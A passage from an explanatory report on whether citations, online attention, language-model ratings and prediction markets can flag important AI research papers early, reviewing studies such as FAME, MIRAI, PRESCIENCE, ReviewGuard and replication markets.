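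Horizons' *Algorithms predict the success of publications* collected other criticisms. Anders Sandberg, then at the University of Oxford, cited the rule that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. Daniel Koch of King's College London objected that DELPHI still defined impact mainly by citations, so it would reward science for referring to itself. Others feared that it would perpetuate old biases about gender and background, a risk that Weis also acknowledges. In the University of Twente's *UT philosophy professor Philip Brey interviewed about ethics of new AI tool* (2025), Brey worries that a newer impact tracker could lead funders to avoid research that breaks historical patterns. Koch's objection matters most for a monitor, because a monitor doesn't hand out grants.

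### Papers that wake up late

Some papers give no early signal at all. Researchers who study citations call a paper that people ignore for years and then suddenly cite heavily a "sleeping beauty". Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, measured how common such papers are, using 22 million papers from across the sciences. They drew a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to those in its best year, then added up how far it fell below the line in each year t:

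B = Σ (ℓ_t − c_t) / max(1, c_t)

Here ℓ_t is the height of the line in year t, and c_t is the number of citations the paper actually received that year. Dividing by c_t means early citations lower the score. A paper with no citations until its fifth year, when it peaks at 20, scores 0 + 4 + 8 + 12 + 16 = 40. That puts it in the top 1% of all papers, which starts at about 33.

Ke and colleagues found no natural gap between sleeping beauties and normal papers, and concluded that delayed recognition is far from exceptional. Glänzel, in *The Myth of Delayed Recognition*, had called it rare after examining 450,000 papers indexed in 1980. These findings are compatible because delays can range continuously from short to long while very few are long. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) estimates that about one in 1,000 papers with few or no citations in their first five years later become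 sleeping beauties, so a monitor would gain little by tracking every neglected paper.

In extreme cases, recognition can take decades. Citations to the 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on a paradox in quantum mechanics did not rise sharply until 1994. Diffusion models took five years to produce competitive images, which is short by comparison. Among the 1,000 most extreme cases of delayed recognition, about 80% received at least three-quarters of their citations from other fields, so specialists in a paper's own field may be the wrong people to ask about its importance.

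A late burst of citations doesn't always mean late recognition. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what became principal component analysis, a way to summarize data with fewer numbers, didn't get its burst until 2002. By then the method had been in textbooks for decades. People were using it without citing Pearson, so counting citations would have missed that use.

### Stars, downloads and posts

Online attention arrives within hours. At ICML 2023, the papers that authors ranked highest among their own attracted about twice as many GitHub stars as those they ranked lowest, so stars carry some information. But stars are free to give, and some people buy them. In a study first released in 2024, Hao He and colleagues estimated that GitHub had millions of suspected fake stars. Most promoted short-lived malware, but some promoted AI projects. Buying stars brought real attention for less than two months,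 which is about when a monitor would most want to rely on stars.

Downloads require slightly more interest from the user. Tim Brody, Stevan Harnad and Leslie Carr showed in 2006 that early downloads of physics preprints correlated moderately with later citations. However, download counts for code and models include automated requests, so one company's testing system can generate as many downloads as a large group of people.

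It is harder to tell whether early attention predicts a paper's citations or helps cause them. arXiv, the main preprint server for physics and computer science, provides a natural experiment because it announces each day's new papers in the order they came in. Some authors submit seconds after the daily deadline to get the top place. In 2009 Asif-ul Haque and Paul Ginsparg found that astrophysics papers in first place had a median of 83% more citations than papers further down. For papers that seemed to be there by accident, the advantage was 44%. Much of the difference between the two figures may be due to authors seeking the top place for the work they thought was their best, but a good part of the advantage came from the position alone.

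Social media may affect citations less than downloads. In a randomized experiment published in 2024, Trevor Branch and ten other scientists with large Twitter followings repeatedly picked five papers from the same journal and month and tweeted about one at random. Downloads of the tweeted papers immediately rose to between 2.6 and 3.9 times those of the others. Three years later, the tweeted papers had only 7% to 12% more citations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A smaller trial in heart and lung surgery had reported a large increase in citations after one year.

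In machine learning, Iain Weissburg and colleagues studied more than 8,000 papers shared by two popular Twitter accounts that select new AI research. The median shared paper had two to three times as many citations as similar papers that the accounts hadn't shared. The researchers matched the two groups on nine characteristics, but couldn't match them on the quality of the ideas. If Branch's result also holds in machine learning, much of the gap reflects the two curators' judgment, and their choices would be a useful signal on the first day. But the posts may cause the extra citations if AI researchers find most of their reading through such accounts. Only a randomized experiment with AI papers could settle this.

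A single post from a famous account can triple a paper's downloads, so downloads are the worst signal to use just after such a post. Independent tests, such as Yu and colleagues' comparison of KANs with perceptrons, are better evidence. A monitor could look for such tests or pay for them.

### Which signals arrive in time?

Developers often adopt a method before it has enough citations to indicate its importance. Rotary position encodings, now common in language models, appeared in a preprint in April 2021. Less than two months later, the volunteer group EleutherAI released GPT-J, a language model that used them. Jamba, a language model built partly on the Mamba architecture, followed the Mamba preprint by four months. Mistral used direct preference optimization in a model it released in December 2023, less than seven months after that method's preprint. The first GPT model came a year after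 "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer architecture it used. These methods all succeeded, so they don't show how quickly developers usually adopt a new one. A laboratory can also use its own invention long before publishing it.

| Time since preprint | Available signals | What they can tell | What developers may have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | Posts and position in listings | Who is promoting the paper, and perhaps what skilled curators think of it | The inventors may already be using the method |
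| One month | Stars, downloads, first attempts to rebuild the method | Whether people are trying it; an independent test can show whether it works at small scale | Outside groups can be training models with it |
| One year | Early returns | Later citations, with a correlation of roughly 0.4 to 0.6 | Released models, as with Jamba, Mistral and the first GPT |
| Three years | The start of a citation curve | Later citations, with a correlation of about 0.8, but not the slowest starters | Built several generations of models on it |

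## Can AI systems pick out important papers from the text?

An AI system can read every paper as soon as the preprint goes online, months before review scores or a useful number of citations are available. If it could recognize important papers from the text, a monitor would no longer have to wait for good evidence.

Researchers usually test this in one of two ways. In a ranking test, a language model reads each paper's title and abstract and gives it a score, and the researchers compare the order of the scores with the order of the papers' later citations. In a pairwise test, the model reads two papers and picks the one it expects to collect more citations or win an award. Ranking tests produce a rank correlation, which is a correlation between two orderings. Pairwise tests produce an accuracy, and a coin toss would score 50%. For bell-curve distributions, a rank correlation of s means that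 the model puts this share of random pairs in the right order:

1/2 + (1/π) arcsin(2 sin(πs/6))

A rank correlation of 0.2 is therefore worth about 57% on random pairs, and one of 0.5 about 67%.

### How the answers leak into the tests

A current language model will rate the abstract of "Attention Is All You Need" very highly, but its training data includes thousands of later papers that build on the Transformer, so the rating reflects the paper's known influence rather than an ability to predict it. Hiding the title would hardly help, because the abstract describes a design that is well covered in the training data.

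A test can exclude hindsight by using only papers published after the model's training cut-off, the date its training data end, but those papers are too recent for anyone to know which will matter in the long run. For a model with a cut-off in late 2025, they all come from the past year. We know a good deal about which papers from 2015 mattered, but the model's training data include that information too. A ten-year test without hindsight would need a model trained only on text from before about 2016, which would have far less knowledge than a current one.

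Outcomes can also leak in through the other information a model receives. If researchers look up an author's h-index today, it includes citations to the paper the model has to judge. A code project's description may mention how many people use it, and a search tool may return articles written years after the paper.

*SCIIMPACT* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a pairwise test that has this problem. It contains 215,928 pairs from 19 fields and covers seven outcomes, including citations, awards, patents and GitHub stars. The team tested GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and eight open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. On citations, o4-mini picked the right paper 69% of the time, and the open models scored between 53% and 63%. Fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) raised the accuracy of the small open model Qwen3-4B from 63% to 70% on citations and from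 68% to 84% on awards.

The papers in the citation test date from 2001 to 2020, so all these models could have read about their later influence. For some of the award pairs, the models had to pick which of two papers by the same scientist won a Nobel Prize. Before fine-tuning, they averaged 74% on those pairs but only 61% on best-paper awards. Nobel-winning work is in textbooks, so the models may have memorized the answers, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that memorization can't explain most of the results, because if it did, fine-tuning would have helped very little. But fine-tuning may have taught the models to use what they had memorized.

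Tao, Thelwall and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Estimate the Likely Technological Impact of Scientific Research?*, tested newer models on even older papers. They had GPT-5-mini, Qwen-Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 score 107,615 biotechnology papers from 1980 to 2015, and compared the scores with how often patents cited each paper. The models were better than random selection at finding papers that many patents cite. But the researchers describe this as a retrospective comparison that does not show the models can forecast in real time.

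### Asking a frontier model

The most discouraging results come from a test that avoided this kind of leak. For *FAME*, Ding, Zhong and colleagues (2026) collected 3,200 arXiv papers on time-series forecasting, sparse attention and image generation. They gave each paper an impact score that combined its citations, influential citations, GitHub stars and online attention. They then asked language models to rate papers from the two months after a given date, and repeated this for each month from June 2024 to November 2025. Each model rated only papers from after its training cut-off. They also gave each model 30 slightly earlier papers with their impact scores as a guide.

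| Model | Average rank correlation with impact |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.20 |

These correlations mean that a model would pick the higher-impact paper from a random pair only 52% to 57% of the time. Each model's top five papers typically included only about one of the five that had the most impact.

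The prompt may partly explain the poor results. The researchers had the models rate novelty, interest and potential impact in whole numbers from 1 to 10, then averaged the three ratings. They did not ask GPT-5.2 to estimate how many citations or stars a paper would get, and a paper can be novel without being popular. Such coarse ratings also produce many ties.

Ding and colleagues also built a system of their own, FAME, which had an average correlation of about 0.53. It starts from embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and learns the path that each topic takes through the space of possible meanings as the years pass. It then scores a new paper by an angle:

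score = cos(z − μ(t), μ′(t))

Here z is the paper's position, μ(t) is the topic's position at time t, and μ′(t) is the direction the topic is moving. A paper scores high if it differs from its topic in the direction the topic is already moving. This is a sensible way to predict popularity, but it could work badly for a paper that changes a field's direction, as the Transformer did when it discarded recurrence.

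FAME's lead over the language models is also partly unfair. Ding and colleagues describe their study as prospective, but they made the predictions after the outcomes existed. They trained FAME on older papers' impact scores as measured at the end of the study. A version meant to use only information available by June 2024 could therefore learn from citations and stars that arrived in 2025, which would have shown which topics were about to gain attention. The language models had only 30 examples with such scores. The researchers concede that this setup departs from real-time forecasting.

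In a further experiment, the language models received FAME's scores before giving their ratings. Their correlations rose to between 0.32 and 0.40, still well below FAME's own, so they would have done better by copying its scores unchanged.

### Training a model on citations

MIRAI, a simpler system than FAME, does well on a broader set of papers. Li and Jacobson designed it to avoid DELPHI's need for data from after publication. It converts a paper's title and abstract into an embedding, and a small neural network predicts the paper's citations from the embedding and the date. On 62,555 arXiv papers from early 2024, MIRAI's ranking had a correlation of 0.58 with citations after two years. The correlation was 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.31 for Hermes 3, a version of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. The 5% of papers that MIRAI ranked highest received 37% of all citations, compared with 23% for GPT-4o's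 top 5% and 19% for Hermes 3's.

Some of this success probably comes from recognizing topics. The arXiv papers cover mathematics, physics and computer science, and the test does not adjust for field. A system can do well just by ranking papers on language models above papers on number theory, which get fewer citations, but this doesn't help anyone choose among papers on language models.

Another of Li and Jacobson's experiments also suggests that MIRAI captures a paper's appeal better than its originality. They used MIRAI to choose source papers for AI-written research proposals and then to pick the best of 32 proposals. GPT-5.4 rated the winners 0.82 points out of 10 higher for significance than proposals written without any selection, but no higher for novelty or technical soundness.

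MIRAI may also benefit from a leak. The team trained the small network only on citations from before the test papers appeared, but used an existing embedding model from NVIDIA. In the longest test, on papers from 2021, MIRAI's predictions had a correlation of 0.62 with citations after five years. The embedding model is newer than those papers, so its training data may have included later work that discussed them.

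Ajith, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *PRESCIENCE*, ran a test closer to what a monitor of AI research would need. It covers about 98,000 AI papers from October 2023 to September 2025, with each author's record as it stood when the paper appeared. The team trained statistical models on the first year's papers and used them to predict 12-month citation counts for the second year's. The rank correlation between predicted and actual counts was 0.46 using only the title and abstract, and 0.37 using only the authors' records and the citation counts of the papers each one built on. Combining all of this with the text of the authors' and cited papers raised the correlation to 0.51. An AI agent that spent up to 12 hours designing and testing its own prediction methods reached 0.53.

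This is clear evidence that an AI paper's text helps predict its early citations. The correlation of 0.46 is higher than the 0.3 or so that earlier evidence implies for human review scores, although the outcomes differ and reviewers aren't only trying to predict citations. But even the agent's predictions were off by an average of 4.3 citations, when the average paper received fewer than six.

*LLM4Impact* (2026) gives a language model even more information, including a paper's venue and its place in the citation network. Authors often learn the venue only months after posting the preprint, so a monitor that relied on it would lose much of the speed that makes using text attractive.

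### ReviewGuard

Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026) report some of the most favourable results in *ReviewGuard*. They built a model of the same name from Qwen2-7B, a small open model from 2024, and first trained it to imitate human reviews. They then rewarded it for ratings that matched a paper's later citations, with a bonus for giving at least 7 out of 10 to papers with more than 150 citations.

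They tested it on the 1,000 most-cited papers that conferences had accepted, asking whether each paper belonged in the more-cited or less-cited half of this group. The version that only imitated reviews was right 61% of the time, and the version trained on citations 70%. The rank correlation with citations rose from 0.29 to 0.43, compared with 0.18 for human reviewers. On the 1,000 most-cited papers that a conference had rejected and another venue later published, accuracy rose from 74% to 80%.

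These numbers probably overstate what the system could do with new papers. The 1,000 accepted papers appear to come from the same pool of 5,567 that the team used for the citation training, so ReviewGuard may already have learned from their citation counts. The researchers also chose both groups by their eventual citations, which a monitor could not do with new papers. When they included all 2,365 rejected papers that were later published, the rank correlation fell from 0.78 to 0.61. The paper also reports correlations of both 0.43 and 0.78 for what it describes as the same accepted papers, so the results need an independent check.

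ReviewGuard also misses most of the papers that a monitor would want it to find. It gave a rating of at least 7 to 10.2% of the heavily cited rejected papers, while human reviewers rated 1.8% of them that highly.

Two of ReviewGuard's successes show why citations are a poor guide to danger. It gave 7.7 both to a paper on MMBench, a test for models that handle images and text, and to a paper on getting around a chatbot's safety rules in about twenty attempts. Human reviewers had given them 5.25 and 4.75 respectively, and each later received more than 1,000 citations. The second paper is far more relevant to misuse, but ReviewGuard's rating for it was no higher.

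### Why the results disagree

| Study | System | Papers to rank or compare | Rank correlation | Share of pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Six general language models, up to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Recent papers on three AI topics | 0.07 to 0.20 | About 52% to 57% |
| Li and Jacobson | GPT-4o and Hermes 3 | Papers from all arXiv fields | 0.31 to 0.34 | About 60% to 61% |
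| Li and Jacobson | MIRAI | The same papers | 0.58 | About 70% |
| Ajith and colleagues | Trained statistical models and an AI agent's designs | Recent AI papers | 0.37 to 0.53 | About 63% to 68% |
| Rasool and colleagues | ReviewGuard | Highly cited accepted papers | 0.43 | About 65% |
| Zhu and colleagues | o4-mini and fine-tuned Qwen3-4B | Pairs with a large gap in citations | Not reported | 69% and 70% |

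Model strength explains little of the disagreement. GPT-4o is much older than GPT-5.2 but had nearly twice its correlation, though on a different test. In the study by Ding and colleagues, GPT-4.1-mini beat the larger GPT-4.1.

The choice of papers seems to matter more. Zhu and colleagues used a pair only if one paper had at least twice as many citations as the other, which excluded the pairs that were closest in citations. Li and Jacobson mixed fields with very different citation rates. Ding and colleagues compared papers within a few narrow topics, so knowing which fields are popular was of little use. Their more recent papers also had at most about a year to make an impact, and early counts depend more on luck.

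Training on past outcomes also helps a lot. MIRAI beat much larger language models on the same papers, and the fine-tuned Qwen3-4B slightly beat o4-mini. But a model trained on one set of papers may not do well on another. SciJudge-4B, a small model that other researchers trained to compare papers, had an average correlation of only about 0.24 on the papers Ding and colleagues used.

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are the strongest general models in these ranking tests. Both scored low, but they are well behind the best models of late 2026. Current systems could therefore do better, especially if a laboratory trained one on the outcomes of its own experiments.

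### Predicting which ideas will work

Whether one method works better than another is a matter of fact, while citations depend partly on fashion. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI systems can predict which of two methods works better before seeing any results. Each pair of methods, such as two ways of getting around a chatbot's safety rules, came from a conference paper that had compared them. An AI system wrote descriptions that left out the results, and people checked the 1,585 pairs in the test. At least one method in each pair was newer than the training cut-off of GPT-4.1, the main model in the study.

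As released, GPT-4.1 picked the better of two methods about 52% of the time, and o3 did about as well. With fine-tuning on 6,000 older pairs and a search tool that returned only papers from before the cut-off, GPT-4.1 reached 77%.

Wen and colleagues describe the models without fine-tuning as no better than random guessing, which may be too harsh. They asked about every pair in both orders and marked the model wrong if its two answers disagreed. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25%, not 50%, so a score of 52% could reflect some skill, depending on how often the model's two answers disagreed.

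The team also recruited 25 experts in language processing to judge 45 of the pairs, all from their own field. Five experts considered each pair, for about nine minutes each, and the majority was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), no better than a coin toss. The fine-tuned system was right on 29 (64.4%). Counting only the expert who did best on each topic, whom the researchers could identify only afterwards, raises the human score to 27 (60.0%). With so few pairs, the system's lead could be luck.

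A system might do well on this test just by spotting which method is newer, because authors usually report that their new method beats the old ones. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found similar accuracy whether the newer or the older method had won. They also added the names of famous laboratories to descriptions of the losing methods, and this did not mislead the system. It scored 63.6% on a small set of unpublished ideas that researchers had already tried out. This was their cleanest test, because none of those projects had been put online.

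The system gives no reasons for its choices, so an official who received an alarm from it would have no argument to examine. When the team trained GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning first, accuracy fell to 48%. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) had more success with explanations in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*. They trained Qwen3-8B on pairs of methods from public leaderboards, and it reached 77.1% without explanations and 71.4% with them. GPT-5, without this training, scored 61.1%. Their main test used methods from the same years as the training examples, so the model may have learned what tended to win in that period. They also report that the skill carried over to papers from 2024 onwards and to the pairs that Wen and colleagues had collected.

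Similar results exist outside AI. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) reports that the models were also right more often when they were more confident. If this holds for AI research, a monitor could act on the confident predictions and ask people to review the rest.

### What happens when someone tries the idea

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Chenglei Si and colleagues studied how much experts' opinions of a research idea change once someone carries it out. Forty-three researchers each carried out a randomly assigned idea, written by either a human expert or an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Expert reviewers rated the ideas beforehand and the finished projects afterwards.

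*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that the overall rating fell much further for the AI system's ideas (1.98 points) than for the human ones (0.63). Before the experiments, reviewers expected the AI ideas to be more effective, rating them 6.00 on average against 4.83 for the human ideas. Afterwards, the AI ideas scored 4.13 and the human ideas 4.78, although this difference could be due to chance.

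The experts had therefore overrated the AI ideas when judging them without results. One reason is that reviewers of an idea have to guess how the experiments will turn out, while reviewers of a finished project can see the results. A published paper includes results, so it should be easier to judge than an idea alone. But predicting whether a method will still work with a thousand times more computing power again requires guessing the outcome of an experiment that nobody has run.

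### The better of two, or one in ten thousand

An accuracy of 77% on pairs is useful to a laboratory deciding which of two experiments to run first, but finding a pivotal paper among thousands is much harder. Suppose a system ranks a pivotal paper above an ordinary one 77% of the time. If there is one pivotal paper among 10,000, each of the other 9,999 has a 23% chance of ranking above it, so on average about 2,300 of them will. With an accuracy of 99%, about 100 would still rank above it, and reducing that number to ten would require an accuracy of 99.9%.

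Pivotal papers might be easier to recognize than this suggests, if they differ from ordinary papers more than the two papers in a typical test pair differ from each other. They might also be harder to recognize, if their importance depends on later work. These studies can't show which is true because their threshold for importance is so low. In Li and Jacobson's test, MIRAI was much better than GPT-4o at finding the most-cited 5% of papers, with an average precision of 0.43 against 0.18. (This measure averages the precision at each of those papers' positions in the ranking, and a random ranking would score about 0.05.) But 5% of their test set is more than 3,000 papers, while one in ten thousand would be about six.

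They have also published predictions that nobody can check yet. One list contains the twenty papers from between April 2025 and April 2026 that MIRAI predicts will collect the most citations within five years, and a second contains the twenty it predicts will become most central. The last results will be in by April 2031.

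## Have prediction markets and investors spotted advances early?

Researchers who publish predictions lose little if they are wrong. In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose value depends on a future event, so bad forecasters lose money to good ones. Investors in AI companies also lose money when they are wrong, but they are betting on the companies' profits rather than on individual papers.

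### From trades to a probability

*Could Gambling Save Science* (Hanson, 1990) explains the mechanism with a bet on rain. A bank sells two coupons together for $10. One is worth $10 if it rains on Monday, and the other is worth $10 if it doesn't. Exactly one will pay out, so the bank takes no risk. If people trade the rain coupon at $3.20, the price implies a 32% chance of rain. Anyone who thinks rain is more likely can expect to profit by buying the rain coupon, which pushes its price up.

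When there are few traders, a buyer may find nobody willing to sell. Many markets on scientific questions therefore use an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade and changes its price after each purchase. In a common version, which Hanson devised later, the price of a "Yes" contract is

p = e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

Here y and n are the numbers of "Yes" and "No" contracts that people have bought, and a larger b makes the price move more slowly. Suppose b is 100 and nobody has traded yet, so the price is 0.50. A trader who believes the true chance is 70% can buy 85 "Yes" contracts for about 51 tokens, which raises the price to 0.70. If the event happens, the trader receives 85 tokens, a profit of 34. If not, the trader loses all 51. By the trader's estimate, the expected profit is about 8 tokens. Any further contract would cost more than 0.70, so the trader does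 best to stop when the price matches their estimate of the probability. The market's sponsor covers the program's losses, which cannot exceed 69 tokens in this example.

Hanson wanted such markets because he thought universities rewarded researchers for being popular and telling a good story instead of for being right. His main example is Alfred Wegener, who published his theory of continental drift in 1915. Most geologists still rejected it when he died in 1930, and geologists generally accepted it only in the 1960s. Hanson imagines Wegener offering a bet at odds that implied a 20% chance that he would be proved right, which a panel of geologists would judge a century later. His opponents would have had to accept that estimate or risk money to lower it, rather than just ridicule him. Colleagues who quietly agreed with him could have backed him without endangering their careers.

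Markets can also pay for new evidence. In another of Hanson's stories, a laboratory spends $300,000 measuring a particle's mass, buys contracts before it publishes the result, and makes $400,000 when the price moves. Similarly, researchers who doubted Kolmogorov–Arnold networks in May 2024 could have bet against them and then profited by publishing a fair comparison.

### Betting on replication

The best evidence on scientific prediction markets comes from replication, in which researchers repeat a published study with new participants to see whether they get the same result. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four projects covering 103 findings from psychology, economics and other social sciences. Researchers filled in a survey, then traded for about two weeks on contracts that paid one token if a finding replicated. About half did. If a final price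 of at least 0.50 counts as a forecast of success, the traders were right on 75 of the 103 findings (73%). The average survey answer was right on 66%, and the difference could be due to chance.

The traders were too optimistic. Their average final price was 0.63, although only 49% of the findings replicated. They expected success for 47 of the 50 findings that replicated (a sensitivity of 94%), but also for 25 of the 53 that failed (a false-positive rate of 47%). Low prices were more reliable, since 28 of the 31 findings priced below 0.50 failed to replicate.

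Later projects found similar or slightly weaker results. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) reports forecasts for 3,000 papers and checks them against the 37 replications available. The market was right 73% of the time. Small groups that discussed each paper, and whose estimates researchers then combined, were right 68% of the time. Group discussion had reached 84% in an earlier test on 25 claims, *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, so results from samples this small vary a lot.

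*Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of 0.43 between market prices and replication outcomes for well-known psychology experiments, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.69. Traders again overestimated the success rate, expecting 70% of replications to succeed when 57% did.

Trading doesn't always improve on a simple rule. For *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, researchers set each opening price from the original study's P value, a standard measure of how easily chance could have produced a result. The opening prices were right 76% of the time and the final prices 69%. The difference may well be noise, but there is no sign that trading improved accuracy.

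*Replication Markets* (2020) proposes using the same method for AI research. A useful contract for a monitor might pay out if a new method still saves computing power in an independent test that uses ten times as much. Someone could check the result within months, and it would partly answer whether the method is important. But nobody appears to have run such markets on a large scale for machine-learning papers.

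### Why importance is harder to bet on

Traders in a replication market get paid once someone has repeated the study, but a contract on whether a paper proves pivotal might take ten years to settle. If money earns 5% a year elsewhere, a guaranteed dollar in ten years is worth only 61 cents today, so even a trader with no doubts would pay no more than that. Hanson's solution is to let people bet with shares or other assets that keep earning a return while they wait.

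Deciding who has won a bet is harder. Hanson's scheme works for questions on which opinion converges as evidence accumulates, such as whether continents move. Whether an advance was pivotal depends on what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. A market that settles by citation count has all the faults of citation counts. If it settles by a poll, traders have to guess what the voters will think.

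There are also too few forecasters. In the first round of the project by Chandrashekar and colleagues, 64 people with $50 each traded on 12 studies, or about $270 a study. At that rate, markets on the 6,552 papers ICML accepted in 2026 would cost about $1.7 million, which a government could easily afford. But they would also require nearly 35,000 people, most of whom would need to understand machine learning.

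AI systems could fill some of these places. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti and colleagues, 2026) reports that markets with both human and AI traders usually matched or beat markets with AI traders alone. But the AI traders might not be very good. *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (Center for Open Science, 2026) describes tests of three automated systems, including a market of trading programs. None was consistently good at predicting replications.

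One advantage of markets over most other signals is that they can reveal secrets. *A Manifold market leaked the AI extinction statement* describes a 2023 market on whether a major public statement about AI would appear by the end of May. The price started at 50%, and traders with no evidence soon pushed it down to 10%. The only buyer on the first day was a user who worked on AI, and the statement appeared before the deadline. Someone at an AI company who knew of an unpublished advance could similarly move a price. But other traders did not at first suspect that this buyer had inside knowledge, and someone monitoring the market could make the same mistake.

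### Markets on AI papers

There is little direct evidence. On Manifold, a site where people trade with play money, one market asked which 2024 paper users would name as the most important in a January 2025 poll. By December 2024 it had nine traders and listed six papers. Four were about machine learning, including a version of Mamba that reads raw bytes. The other two were about an unusual superconductor and a treatment for age-related metabolic disease. None of the six had a price above 4%, while an unlabelled entry, apparently for any paper not listed, stood at 90%.

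They were probably right. The list did not include AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's system for predicting how proteins fit together with other molecules, which had appeared in May. It also left out the February paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek that introduced GRPO, a training method DeepSeek later used for its best-known model. Nobody seems to have written up the poll's result. On a related question, traders gave only a 24% chance that users would pick the same paper in 2025 and in 2030.

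Markets on citations have attracted even less interest. Accrue, a site that tracks prediction markets, lists seven on how many citations particular NeurIPS 2023 papers would receive, and none had more than four traders. It also shows that eight people bet on which prize-winning ICML 2023 paper would be the most cited by the end of 2025. By comparison, it shows 215 traders in a market on whether *Science* magazine's breakthrough of 2023 would be related to AI, a question that the well-known magazine would settle quickly.

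Forecasters do better when the question is precise. A week before announcing how often their two committees had disagreed, the NeurIPS 2014 chairs asked users of SciCast, a science forecasting market, to predict the figure. SciCast's *Can you predict the degree of consistency of NIPS reviewers?* (2014) defined an inconsistent decision and named the announcement that would settle the question. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* reports a median forecast of about 30% and a result of about 26%. The chairs themselves had guessed 25% and 20%, so one of them was closer than the crowd. The crowd's forecast of how reviewers behave was good, but it required no judgment about any paper.

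A little evidence suggests that crowds can resist hype. On Metaculus, where forecasters submit probabilities and earn points for accuracy instead of trading, 66 people forecast whether *Nature* would publish a paper that claimed a breakthrough in superconductivity (*Will a recent paper claiming a breakthrough in high-T superconductivity be published*). Their combined forecast was 9%, and *Nature* did not publish it. But a forecaster who gave every sensational paper a low probability would usually be right, and would miss the rare one that deserved the excitement.

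### The wager on the Transformer

In 2022 Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech and Jonathan Frankle, then at Harvard, bet on whether a "Transformer-like model" would still lead on most language-processing benchmarks on 1 January 2027. Frankle said yes and Rush said no.

On Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, which copies the terms of the wager, "yes" traded at 56% in August 2025 and had reached 64% by April 2026, with 129 traders. Metaculus (2024) asked almost the same question, and its forecasters were much more confident. They were at 98% in November 2025, up from 90% earlier, but there were only 19 of them.

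If the true probability was 98%, anyone who bought "yes" on Manifold at 64% could expect a profit of about 53% within nine months. In a busy market with real money, traders would quickly have taken that profit and closed the gap. Manifold uses play money, which is a weaker incentive, and the two groups may also have disagreed about what counts as a Transformer.

Hybrids of Mamba and the Transformer, such as Jamba, are the main difficulty, and traders have argued about whether they count as Transformers. One trader reported Rush saying that mixture-of-experts models, which send each word through only some parts of the network, count if the experts are Transformers, but this doesn't settle the status of Mamba hybrids. The mathematics doesn't settle it either, because Mamba's inventors, Tri Dao and Albert Gu, showed in 2024 that models of its kind are closely related to a form of attention.

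Other markets use different criteria. Manifold's *Significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture by 2027?* counts "a significant fusion of a transformer with other components" as a new architecture, so a hybrid could count as a Transformer in one market and as its successor in another. Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027* lists the parts a model must have to qualify, but the market's creator uses their own judgment to choose the model. In Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?*, traders had to ask whether Mamba was a Transformer.

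Rush's reasoning is more useful to a monitor than any of these prices. He told the CS224U podcast (2022) that he had made the bet because of S4, an alternative to the Transformer that Gu had helped develop. He hoped that someone like Gu, with a small budget, would develop something radically new. Fourteen months later, Gu and Dao posted Mamba. Rush had named the right person and family of methods, but he had also predicted that he would lose the bet. He said that companies avoid big changes because they plan expensive training runs years ahead, and that chip designers then build hardware for the design already in use.

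Rush worked on translation software in 2017 and saw at once that the Transformer was useful for translation, but he doesn't think he could have foreseen its importance for the rest of machine learning.

At least one public forecast about Mamba was bolder. Soon after the preprint, an article that Manifold users turned into a market (Manifold's *An alternative to the transformer*) predicted that a rival to the transformer would win real adoption in 2024. Jamba's release in March 2024 supports the forecast, although Jamba still uses some attention.

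A question about architecture can also draw attention away from where progress is happening. One Manifold trader sold a bet against the Transformer because they expected researchers to focus on better training with methods like GRPO. Much of the progress did come from better training, but nobody could have learned that from the market's odds.

### AI timelines in 2022

Metaculus also has a long-running question about when the first "weakly general" AI will become publicly known. To qualify, a single system must do well on several tests, including holding a convincing conversation, answering school mathematics questions and learning a difficult Atari game. In April and May 2022, the median forecast became roughly a decade earlier.

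The usual explanation is three results from that spring. The Chinchilla paper appeared on 29 March. In early April, Google presented PaLM, a Transformer with 540 billion parameters that could explain jokes and solve reasoning problems. DeepMind followed on 12 May with Gato, a single, fairly small network that could play Atari games, caption images and control a robot arm.

Chinchilla has the best claim of the three to be a pivotal advance, though a borderline one. PaLM mostly showed what an existing design could do when it was much larger, which was a good reason to expect capable AI sooner but not a new method. Gato fitted the wording of the question unusually well because one system did many unrelated tasks, but it had little influence on the language models that advanced fastest over the next few years.

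Two papers from earlier that year arguably mattered more than Gato. In January, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that large models solve harder problems if they write out intermediate steps, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. In March, OpenAI described InstructGPT, which learned from human ratings to follow instructions and led to ChatGPT. The large change in the forecast came only weeks after the InstructGPT paper. Forecasters may have responded to chain-of-thought prompting indirectly, since PaLM's best reasoning results depended on it.

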